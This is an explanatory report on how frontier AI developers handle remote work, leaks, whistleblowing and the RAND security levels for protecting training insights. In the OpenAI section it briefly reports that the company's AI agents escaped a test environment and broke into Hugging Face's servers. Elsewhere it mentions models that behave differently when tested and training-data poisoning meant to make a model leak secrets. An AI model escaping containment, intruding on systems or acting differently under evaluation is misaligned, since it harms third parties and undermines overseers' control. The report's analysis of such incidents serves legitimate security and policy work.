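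Handing over a recruit's laptop in person is less convenient than posting it, and it is a weak barrier on its own because a helper can collect the laptop and connect it at home for someone else. It works better when whoever hands it over checks that the recruit is the person who was interviewed. The company also has to watch for remote-control software and hardware afterwards, as it should for everyone.

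Regular office visits are probably the strongest of these remedies, because a stand-in has to keep coming back and talk sensibly about the work. They also limit how many jobs each stand-in can cover. If every employer required one week a month in the office, as Anthropic does for some staff who live far away, one stand-in could cover at most four jobs. Five could cover 20, whereas Kejia Wang's helpers kept hundreds of computers running. Stand-ins who could pass for engineers would also cost far more than the New Jersey helpers, who together received less than 14% of what the scheme earned.

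Meeting employees in person helps against a scheme that depends on placing many workers, but it offers little protection against a government that wants one particular developer's secrets. Such a government could afford to pay one convincing engineer to attend every week, or to recruit someone who already works there under their own name. To protect against that kind of spy, the developer has to rely on limiting what each employee can access.

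The FBI warns that aggressive checks carry an unusually high risk of flagging legitimate employees and screening out qualified applicants, and that lists of suspicious names can harm people whose identities the North Koreans stole. It recommends combining several weak signals, which different departments may hold. The personnel office might know that an employee keeps changing bank accounts, the IT department might know that his laptop runs remote-control software, and his manager might notice that a different person seems to be doing his job in the afternoons.

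Meeting every recruit in person avoids singling anyone out by name or nationality. Recruits who can't travel easily because of a disability, caring duties or a visa would need another arrangement, such as a visit from a member of staff. The fares would be a minor expense for a developer that pays researchers as much as the leading companies do.

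## OpenAI: secrecy, leaks and safety objections

OpenAI has argued with its staff since 2024 about what they may tell outsiders. It has dismissed at least five members of its research and safety staff for allegedly mishandling information, two in 2024 and three in 2026, and four of them have publicly disputed its reasons. Over roughly the same period, the company began to restrict what employees could discuss with each other in its offices.

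### The stolen forum and the memo to the board

Early in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from an online forum where staff discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. Executives told staff at a meeting in the San Francisco office that April and informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) described a week of unwelcome attention for the company.

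The hacker could copy these ideas only because people had typed them. Remote teams type their ideas more often, but people who share an office also message each other, and nobody has reported where the forum's users were working.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the OpenAI team that studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people, thought the company was too exposed to foreign spies. He wrote a memo about this and, after a major security incident, sent it to the board. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that HR then gave him an official warning and called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

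In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* links the dismissals to a power struggle, since Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI had investigated internally, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

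In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He described this as normal practice at OpenAI. He also said the company had told him that he was fired rather than warned because of the security memo. OpenAI replied that his concerns had not led to his departure. Izmailov does not appear to have answered publicly.

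If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he used a proper internal channel for his objection and the company punished him for it. But his is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI has not published the document or its investigation. Neither side has suggested that his work location mattered, and he could have emailed both the memo and the document from anywhere.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

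Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of his shares at nearly $2 million. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former staff from the agreement.

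An agreement like this could do more to suppress warnings than any choice between remote and office work. It binds remote and office staff equally, and it takes effect just as they become free to speak without fear of dismissal. OpenAI changed the policy within days of press coverage, after internal complaints had apparently failed to change it.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. TIME counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The Hill also lists Anthropic, where one of the DeepMind signatories had worked before. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the dangers they feared mostly did not involve breaking the law, while confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies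 they were worried about. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked developers to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to punish staff who shared risk-related secrets publicly after other routes had failed.

That last request is the most contentious, because employees would have to judge when the other routes had failed. A company can reasonably worry that someone who lost an argument about a launch will decide that the process failed. To address this, the signatories asked for an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, so that few people would need to go public.

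Within weeks, whistleblowers wrote to the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements had kept staff from reporting safety concerns to regulators, according to Improve the News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns*. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of senators pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. That October, the company published a policy on raising concerns, which includes a hotline and a ban on retaliation.

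Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish. Both men described a management problem that would have affected staff wherever they worked, and neither blamed remote work.

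### Tents inside the office

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had overhauled its security, in an article whose opening OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reproduces. The newspaper relied on several people close to the company. They described stricter vetting of staff and four further measures:

- Information "tenting", under which staff could see and discuss only the projects they had clearance for.
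- Fingerprint scanners controlling access to parts of the offices.
- Offline computers for some of the company's proprietary technology.
- A rule that internal systems could not connect to the internet without explicit approval, which was meant to stop anyone copying out model weights.

The clearest example of tenting is OpenAI's work on o1, a model code-named Strawberry during development and released in September 2024. According to Dataconomy (2025), only team members cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Engineers on the project therefore had to know whether nearby colleagues were cleared before mentioning their work.

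These measures vary in how they affect remote staff. Tenting can apply to a phone call as easily as to a chat over lunch, and a block on outgoing internet connections works the same wherever the engineer sits. But fingerprint scanners protect a 

physical place, and offline computers may be usable only there. OpenAI could tighten both without changing its general attendance rule, and the reported measures include no such change, but people whose work moved onto isolated machines would have to come in for it.

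The reported motive poorly explains some of OpenAI's security measures. OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek used ChatGPT data for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation only requires access to the product, so fingerprint scanners at the office don't prevent it. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that no single incident had prompted the changes, as Design & Reuse reported, and its restrictions on o1 began before DeepSeek released its model.

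No one has published a count of leaks before and after tenting. Tenting did not stop leaks altogether. In September 2026, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security worries it had raised. Without knowing how many people had clearance, outsiders can't tell whether tenting failed or more would have leaked without it. Tenting also doesn't protect against a hidden recorder like the one OpenAI found if the people talking near it have clearance.

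### What tenting does to casual contact

Employers usually defend shared offices by saying that people learn from unplanned conversations, but tenting prohibits many of those conversations. If 20 of the 100 people on a floor are cleared for a new model, only 190 of the 4,950 possible pairs (3.8%) may discuss it. A cleared engineer who runs into a colleague at random has about a 19% chance (19 in 99) of meeting someone she can talk to about it.

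These figures overstate the loss if the company seats the 20 together, because most of her chance encounters will then be with people inside the tent. She could still get as much feedback from her own team, which the online retailer's engineers did not when they worked from home. She would mainly lose contact with other teams. Microsoft's staff had a similar loss when they worked remotely, though nobody had chosen which contacts to cut.

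People also talk about more than their projects, so a recruit without clearance can still learn that the company takes test failures seriously, and a colleague can notice that someone has started drinking. But a casual question like "did you check whether it behaves differently when it knows it's a test?" requires some knowledge of the model, and the best person in the building to ask it may not have clearance.

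Tenting also removes part of the office's advantage over remote work for raising early doubts about secret projects. An engineer in the office has to ask whether a colleague has clearance before mentioning a worry, which turns a casual remark into a formal one. In an online channel, membership can show who has clearance, so she can post the worry without checking.

The amount of casual contact that survives depends on how finely the company divides access to its secrets. One person told the Financial Times that OpenAI staff at first had access to everything or nothing, and that the company later let more people see the particular parts they needed. Nobody has published figures on how much contact fell, or on whether fewer people raised concerns. A developer could reduce the harm by putting a member of a safety team on every restricted project and letting that person take objections to a reviewer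 outside it. If safety staff saw only the finished model, they would have little time to change anything.

### Letters, reorganisations and a disputed dismissal

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and outside experts wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to block OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that in early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI.

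The largest statement came in July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 staff at leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

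A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous, compared with 46% in the smaller and more hostile right-to-warn letter. People may have been readier to give their names because executives also signed the statement, so signing it was hardly dissent. OpenAI accounted for 330 of the first-day signatures. The list gives employers and job titles but doesn't identify remote staff, so it can't show whether they were more or less willing to sign.

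Objections inside OpenAI are harder to trace. In January 2026, the company dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff notice this. The argument is fair, but the same uncertainty means outsiders can't assume retaliation either.

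OpenAI also broke up teams that might have taken up an employee's concerns. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other work. Later in 2026, OpenAI split up the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, reported that repeated reorganisations had frustrated staff.

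*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a 2024 Platformer article, describes a familiar cycle in which a company sets up a team to worry about harm, loses interest, deprives it of resources, and then dissolves it and declares its work to be everyone's responsibility when members speak out. The journalist is generalising from a few cases at Meta, Google and OpenAI, and spreading safety staff among product teams could in principle give them more influence. But an engineer with a tentative concern needs to know whom to tell, and working in the same building is of limited use if that person's team has been dissolved.

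### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a programme manager on its safety team, Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said its investigation found that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

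Each has given an account of the reasons:

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR, with no details | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep AI models open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept senior staff informed |
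| Wang | Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni's joint letter of 8 October to OpenAI's oversight bodies, published in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, also denies that they were the source of The Information's article about Astra. They argue that they had no motive, since the article damaged their efforts to persuade companies not to build models that people can't monitor.

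OpenAI disputes their version. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company added that all three had broken its policies more than once. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company called the matter a breach of trust.

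OpenAI has not published the messages or documents at issue, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak and colleagues concede in their letter that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies while the work went on. If so, they may have followed their team's customs and still broken a rule as the security department understood it. That would be consistent with both their complaint about unclear limits and OpenAI's claim that they ignored procedure.

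Aschenbrenner had made much the same defence two years earlier, when he said that staff routinely showed safety ideas to outside researchers. In both disputes, the employees cited what colleagues normally did, but an employer can still enforce a written policy that its staff have stopped following. A company that wants staff to consult outside experts should therefore write down who may send what to whom, as the three asked in their letter.

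Location hardly appears in the dispute. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, whereas Balesni referred to an "exit call". Wang's problem was an email account that still had too much access, which would be the same wherever Wang worked. The letter's signatories defend "high-trust, high-bandwidth" work with colleagues and outsiders but do not say that this requires meeting in person.

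The three dismissed employees warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Seeing a guard escort a colleague to the door may discourage people from speaking up more than reading about it at home, but no survey has tested whether either group now speaks up less. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Its plan for embedded assessments the following month, with a secure room on site for METR and other groups, suggests that it has not done so. Outside evaluators who work in the building might hear more from staff informally, if staff feel safe talking to them.

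In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It quotes current and former employees who see "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the near term. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, which concern testing and oversight rather than where people work.

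### Which channels people used

| Episode | Channel | Reported link to location |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, 2023 | Staff forum that a hacker copied | None |
| Aschenbrenner, dismissed 2024 | Memo to the board, document sent to outside researchers | None |
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Refusal to sign, then the press | None |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | Open letter | None |
| Complaint about OpenAI's agreements, 2024 | Regulator | None |
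| Work on o1 | Conversation | Clearance rule applied in shared office space |
| Opposition to restructuring, 2025 | Letter to two attorneys general | None |
| Safety executive, dismissed January 2026 | Objection inside the company | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Public statement | None |
| Article about Astra, September 2026 | Press, source unknown | None |
| Three dismissals, October 2026 | Contact with METR and others, an executive's email account, then an open letter | None |

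Most of these episodes involve writing, but they are a poor guide to how OpenAI's staff usually object. If a researcher persuades her manager over coffee to repeat a test, there is no letter, lawsuit or news story. Public records therefore show the objections that failed or that people never tried to settle informally. A list like this would miss nearly all of the benefit of shared offices if they help mainly by resolving disagreements early, and it would also miss the harm if they discourage people from objecting at all.

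### Reporting policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The October 2024 version lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of it. Reports about that executive can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that such a clause exists. A co-founder had acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's earlier severance agreements contained such clauses. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since October 2024.

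Google DeepMind relies mainly on Google's general rules for reporting concerns. Google's code of conduct tells staff to report suspected violations of the code, company policy or the law to a manager, the personnel department or a helpline, and it forbids retaliation. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its nearest equivalent to Anthropic's policy, describes dangerous capabilities and the company's planned responses. The version published in 2025 did not set up a separate way for researchers to report concerns that DeepMind was ignoring the framework.

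Anthropic's policy is better suited to the typical AI safety complaint, in which a company may have broken a promise without breaking a law. Google's policy has the advantage of established staff who handle all kinds of complaints. Neither company has published how many safety reports it receives or what happens to them, so readers can compare only the companies' stated commitments.

Both sets of rules cover remote staff in principle, because anyone can use a helpline from home. However, office staff may be more likely to hear what happened to colleagues who used one.

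### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or using contracts to prevent them from reporting it. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and brief directors on the reports every quarter.

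SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this restriction to late amendments. An engineer on a product team who discovers a falsified test might not qualify. A reported danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself, which is probably easier when a developer has ignored its own published safety plan.

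SB 53 would have helped only a little in the disputes at OpenAI. Because METR is a private organisation, telling it about a risk does not in itself count as a protected report, and neither does telling a journalist. Korbak, Wang and Balesni might have protection for concerns they raised inside the company if they could show that those concerns contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

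In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel where people who work with providers of AI models can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. Reports can be anonymous and in any official EU language. Legal protection against retaliation was due to start in August 2026, under national laws that follow the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. The directive covers more people than SB 53 because it includes contractors, former staff and job applicants. But its subject matter is narrower, since a dangerous launch that complies with the Act is outside the channel's scope.

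US Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close that gap by protecting staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned the government. Under Grassley's bill, that employee would need only a reasonable belief in the danger.

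Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed it as in committee in July 2026. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate's had cleared the Armed Services Committee. The defence bill could still pass without the amendment.

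The U.S. House of Representatives' separate draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also contains a section against retaliation. But the draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees could gain a federal right but lose some of their protections under SB 53.

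### Staff who work somewhere else

Under these laws, location can affect whether an employee has any protection at all:

| Law | A researcher at home in Texas for a San Francisco developer | A researcher at home in France for the same developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| EU channel and directive | Can send a report, but would struggle to enforce protection | Covered for breaches of the AI Act |
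| Proposed federal law | Covered | Uncertain |

SB 53 contains no rule about where an employee must work to be protected. California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not apply to events outside it, and in employment cases they look closely at where the person does the job. The researcher in Texas could reply that the retaliation took place in San Francisco, where her managers decided to dismiss her. Someone who lives in Nevada and spends one week a month in the San Francisco office would have a better argument, because part of the work takes place in California. Nobody appears to have tested these arguments in court.

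A federal law would remove the uncertainty for staff in other states, but not necessarily for those abroad. American courts usually apply federal employment protections only within the United States unless Congress clearly extends them further. In 2014, a federal appeals court applied that principle to the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, rejecting a retaliation claim by a man who had worked for Siemens in China.

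In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including Google DeepMind's staff in London, who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and report it in the public interest. The law doesn't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of people. On that point, a researcher in London has stronger protection than a colleague in California. A developer that hires across borders could remove the difference by promising all its staff, in their contracts, the strongest protection any of them has.

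## RAND's 2026 security levels: when remote work would be restricted or banned

Even a developer that protects its staff in Texas and France equally well may decide that some work is too sensitive for anyone to do at home. RAND's July 2026 report, the most detailed proposal for when to restrict remote work, sets out five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. At level 4, staff could work on a protected insight only from approved offices. At level 5, they might also have to live on site.

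RAND describes what a developer would probably have to do to keep a given insight from a given kind of attacker. It does not recommend that any company adopt these rules, and it leaves companies to decide which insights justify them. A developer could apply level 5 to one training method and level 2 to everything else, and an engineer who never worked with that method could keep working from home.

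### From weights to know-how

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts and introduced the levels as a scheme for protecting model weights, with five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a thief has to move a very large file, and few people need to read all of it. From level 2 upwards, the developer would keep weights on servers and never on laptops. Level 2 also already included "stringent remote work policies". At level 4, hardware would limit how fast data could leave the system. RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

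Limiting data transfer does little to protect an idea that fits in a sentence. According to RAND, how hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. An engineer can memorise a trick that takes a few lines of code, but not a training system that takes tens of thousands. Some of the most valuable ideas are small. The attention mechanism central to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

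Such ideas are valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. That is an efficiency gain of roughly 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) each year. A rival that stole a typical year's improvements could in principle reach the same performance with a little over a third of the computing power, though it would still need chips, data and good engineers.

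### Five attackers and 44 ways in

RAND describes five kinds of attacker, and each level should stop the attacker with the same number.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or disloyal insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million. An insider has much less money but much more access |
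| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The 44 methods of attack range from stolen passwords to a military takeover. RAND carried over 38 of them from its work on weights and added six that matter mainly for insights:

- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets
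- getting information from former employees
- drawing secrets out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

The experts RAND consulted worried most about people, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party.

Remote work makes some of these attacks easier. Homes, hotels and shared workspaces are harder to guard than a company office, and someone working from home can't ask a colleague in person whether they really sent a suspicious email. RAND's 2024 report cites a breach at LastPass, a password manager company, that began with out-of-date media software on an employee's personal computer.

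Offices also have weaknesses. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, which RAND cites, 91% of attempts to obtain sensitive information just by looking succeeded, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The recorder that OpenAI found in its conference room would count as a hidden device. RAND did not estimate how much information leaks from homes compared with offices, so its list of attacks can't show which is safer.

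### The rules at each level

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, as well as the measures for protecting model weights at the same level. Level 1 adds basic precautions, such as confidentiality agreements and software that detects intruders.

At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it, and staff may not send it by text message or personal email. Departing employees go through a formal exit procedure. The company also needs a way for staff to report "security concerns (including insider abuses) without fear of reprisal", which is the only whistleblower protection in the scheme.

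Level 3 is the first level designed to stop insiders. The company screens recruits, randomly checks desks and devices, and uses software that flags departures from each person's normal behaviour. It also divides its research into formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. Staff must use company devices for this work, and software limits screenshots, printing and copying. They may still work from home, but the access system can take location into account, so a company could let someone open a file at home in California but not in Beijing.

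Level 3 should catch thefts like Linwei Ding's uploads, but Google's tracking software missed them for more than a year, so having the right measure doesn't guarantee that a company will run it well.

Level 4 is the first to strictly limit location. RAND's full description limits access to a small set of approved "office locations" and rules it out while travelling or from rented desks, even over a secure connection. The summary table's wording, "remote work from only approved fixed locations", is looser and might seem to allow an approved home. Under the full description, Anthropic staff who come in for one week a month could not access a protected insight in the other three weeks unless the company opened an approved office near their homes. A North Korean worker controlling a laptop in someone's spare room would also lose access.

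Other level 4 rules affect employees' private lives. Staff need approval for international travel and must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They must take holidays so that a stand-in might notice any misuse of their access. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. An insider-risk team compares door records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of staff communications. Guards may search people as they leave.

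At level 5, nobody may work remotely on a protected insight. Staff may discuss it only inside approved areas, even in personal conversations. Only people with government clearance, or an equivalent check, have access, and their travel may be restricted or forbidden. The buildings meet the standard for SCIFs, the secure rooms that US intelligence agencies use. Some staff might have to live on site or next door, which RAND says would limit unsupervised contact and allow more continuous oversight.

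RAND's strict location rules therefore start at the level where the expected attacker is a state. The level designed for disloyal employees still permits work from home, so a company that wants everyone back in the office because it distrusts its staff will find little support in these rules.

Level 5 would not recreate an ordinary office either. People in the most sensitive compartments can belong to only one compartment, or to a closely related set, and cannot discuss their work with anyone outside it. Engineers could still learn from teammates beside them, as they did at the online retailer, but a chance conversation with another team would often break the rules.

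### One researcher and a training recipe

RAND illustrates the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data at a frontier developer. Another team has found a recipe for training models with far less computing power than competitors use. Chen needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix so that she can decide which data her team should collect next.

Without compartments, Chen messages a colleague on the other team. He pastes the whole recipe, including its exact settings and the analysis behind them, into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who broke into her laptop or the account of anyone in the channel would get an idea worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, and nobody can tell how many copies exist.

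At level 3, the recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE and Chen's work to one called SUMMIT. The person in charge of ALPINE approves her request. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, leaving out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. Someone who breaks into SUMMIT gets only the summary, and an insider who keeps asking other compartments for material leaves a record of those requests.

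At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, and the two teams work in separate secure buildings. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary together, and a security officer reviews it. Staff then carry it on a storage device to a handover point under a two-person rule, and wipe the device afterwards.

Most of the improvement between the first version and the second has nothing to do with location. The recipe would still have ended up in the Slack channel if Chen had worked beside her colleague, and the level 3 procedure would work just as well if she were at home. Level 5 protects against a spy who can break into almost any network, but a question that once took minutes to answer might take days. RAND does not estimate the delay. Researchers who ask such questions every week would probably start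 to guess at the answers.

### How far to trust the levels

RAND based the levels on expert judgement. Twenty people took part in its May 2025 workshop, ten in person over two days in San Francisco and ten asynchronously. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants judged whether each kind of attacker could carry out each attack and whether the proposed defences would work. RAND turned their yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and looked for gaps between attack and defence. It later collected comments on a draft, including from attendees at a meeting of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

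A high score therefore means that most of these experts thought an attack was feasible. It doesn't show how often such attacks happen or how many a rule would prevent. RAND also drew on documented thefts, which prove that an attack is possible, but nobody measured whether companies leaked less after banning remote work.

The group knew much more about security than about AI research. Four participants specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in attacks that exploit people, one in AI research and one in AI safety. None was listed as an expert in whistleblowing or in how organisations handle dissent. This makes the group a reasonable source on how a spy might steal a recipe but a poor one on how the defences would affect a research team.

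Even the security experts disagreed about the higher levels. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, whereas most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states. In the argument over productivity, both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strict measures would greatly reduce productivity, and they disagreed mainly about which should take priority.

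The experts RAND interviewed about model weights had disagreed more. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. If the first group is right and the same holds for insights, developers could let people work from home even when a foreign government is after their secrets. But if the second group is right, a ban would disrupt employees' lives without stopping the most capable spies.

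The workshop also took place more than a year before the report came out, and AI may be making attackers with few resources more dangerous. Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports and proposes a national programme to reach the top level, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help such attackers. If a $10,000 attack can soon achieve what used to cost $1 million, the budgets in RAND's table will become a poor guide to which level a company needs.

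### Where the developers stand

No developer appears to have published a rating of itself against the insight levels. The best public estimate uses RAND's older scheme for securing model weights. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, that a few might have started on parts of level 4, and that some were well behind. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that prepares developers for level 5, so she has unusual access to their security teams, but also an interest in showing that they need to do more.

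In the same talk she said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND's level 2 forbids this, so any company that allowed it did not fully meet level 2. OpenAI's project-by-project clearances resemble the compartments of level 3, and its fingerprint scanners and offline computers resemble parts of level 4. A company can adopt a few of a level's measures without meeting the rest, and RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another.

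Thiergart doubted that AI companies could simply copy government practice. She expected the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes to reduce productivity too much, and thought US clearances took too long. RAND's example of how level 5 might work is a developer limiting access to cleared Americans, which would be a serious problem because many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought it would be very hard to persuade leading engineers to move to data centres in the desert.

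### Secure offices in several cities

Thiergart's group has since drafted its own standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The first draft, from March, would solve the last of those problems by letting a developer spread its most sensitive work over several sites. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft notes that this does not mean they endorse it.

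Under the draft, the developer would run a network with no connection to the outside world. People could reach it only from "Red Zones", which are hardened rooms with no wireless devices and normally no windows. A Red Zone could be far from the data centre, for example in a San Francisco office, with an encrypted link between them. Engineers could not work on this network from home, but a distributed team could work from secure offices in different cities. The weights would sit in inner areas of the network, each of which would have to be in a single building.

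The draft sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only the top tier may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If a developer wanted 200 researchers to work in a Red Zone every day, it would have to vet nearly all of them to the highest standard or pay people to escort them.

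Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, argues that only governments have the powers level 5 requires. It adds that companies have too little reason to pay for that level of security themselves, because the benefit to national security would go to everyone.

The task force aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for developers to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. It has begun with secure buildings and specialised hardware because they take years to prepare. A developer could therefore keep its present remote-work policy while it builds the rooms a stricter policy would need. The standard could still change. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a research mentoring programme, lists plans for another version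 and for voluntary industry standards with the US standards agency NIST.

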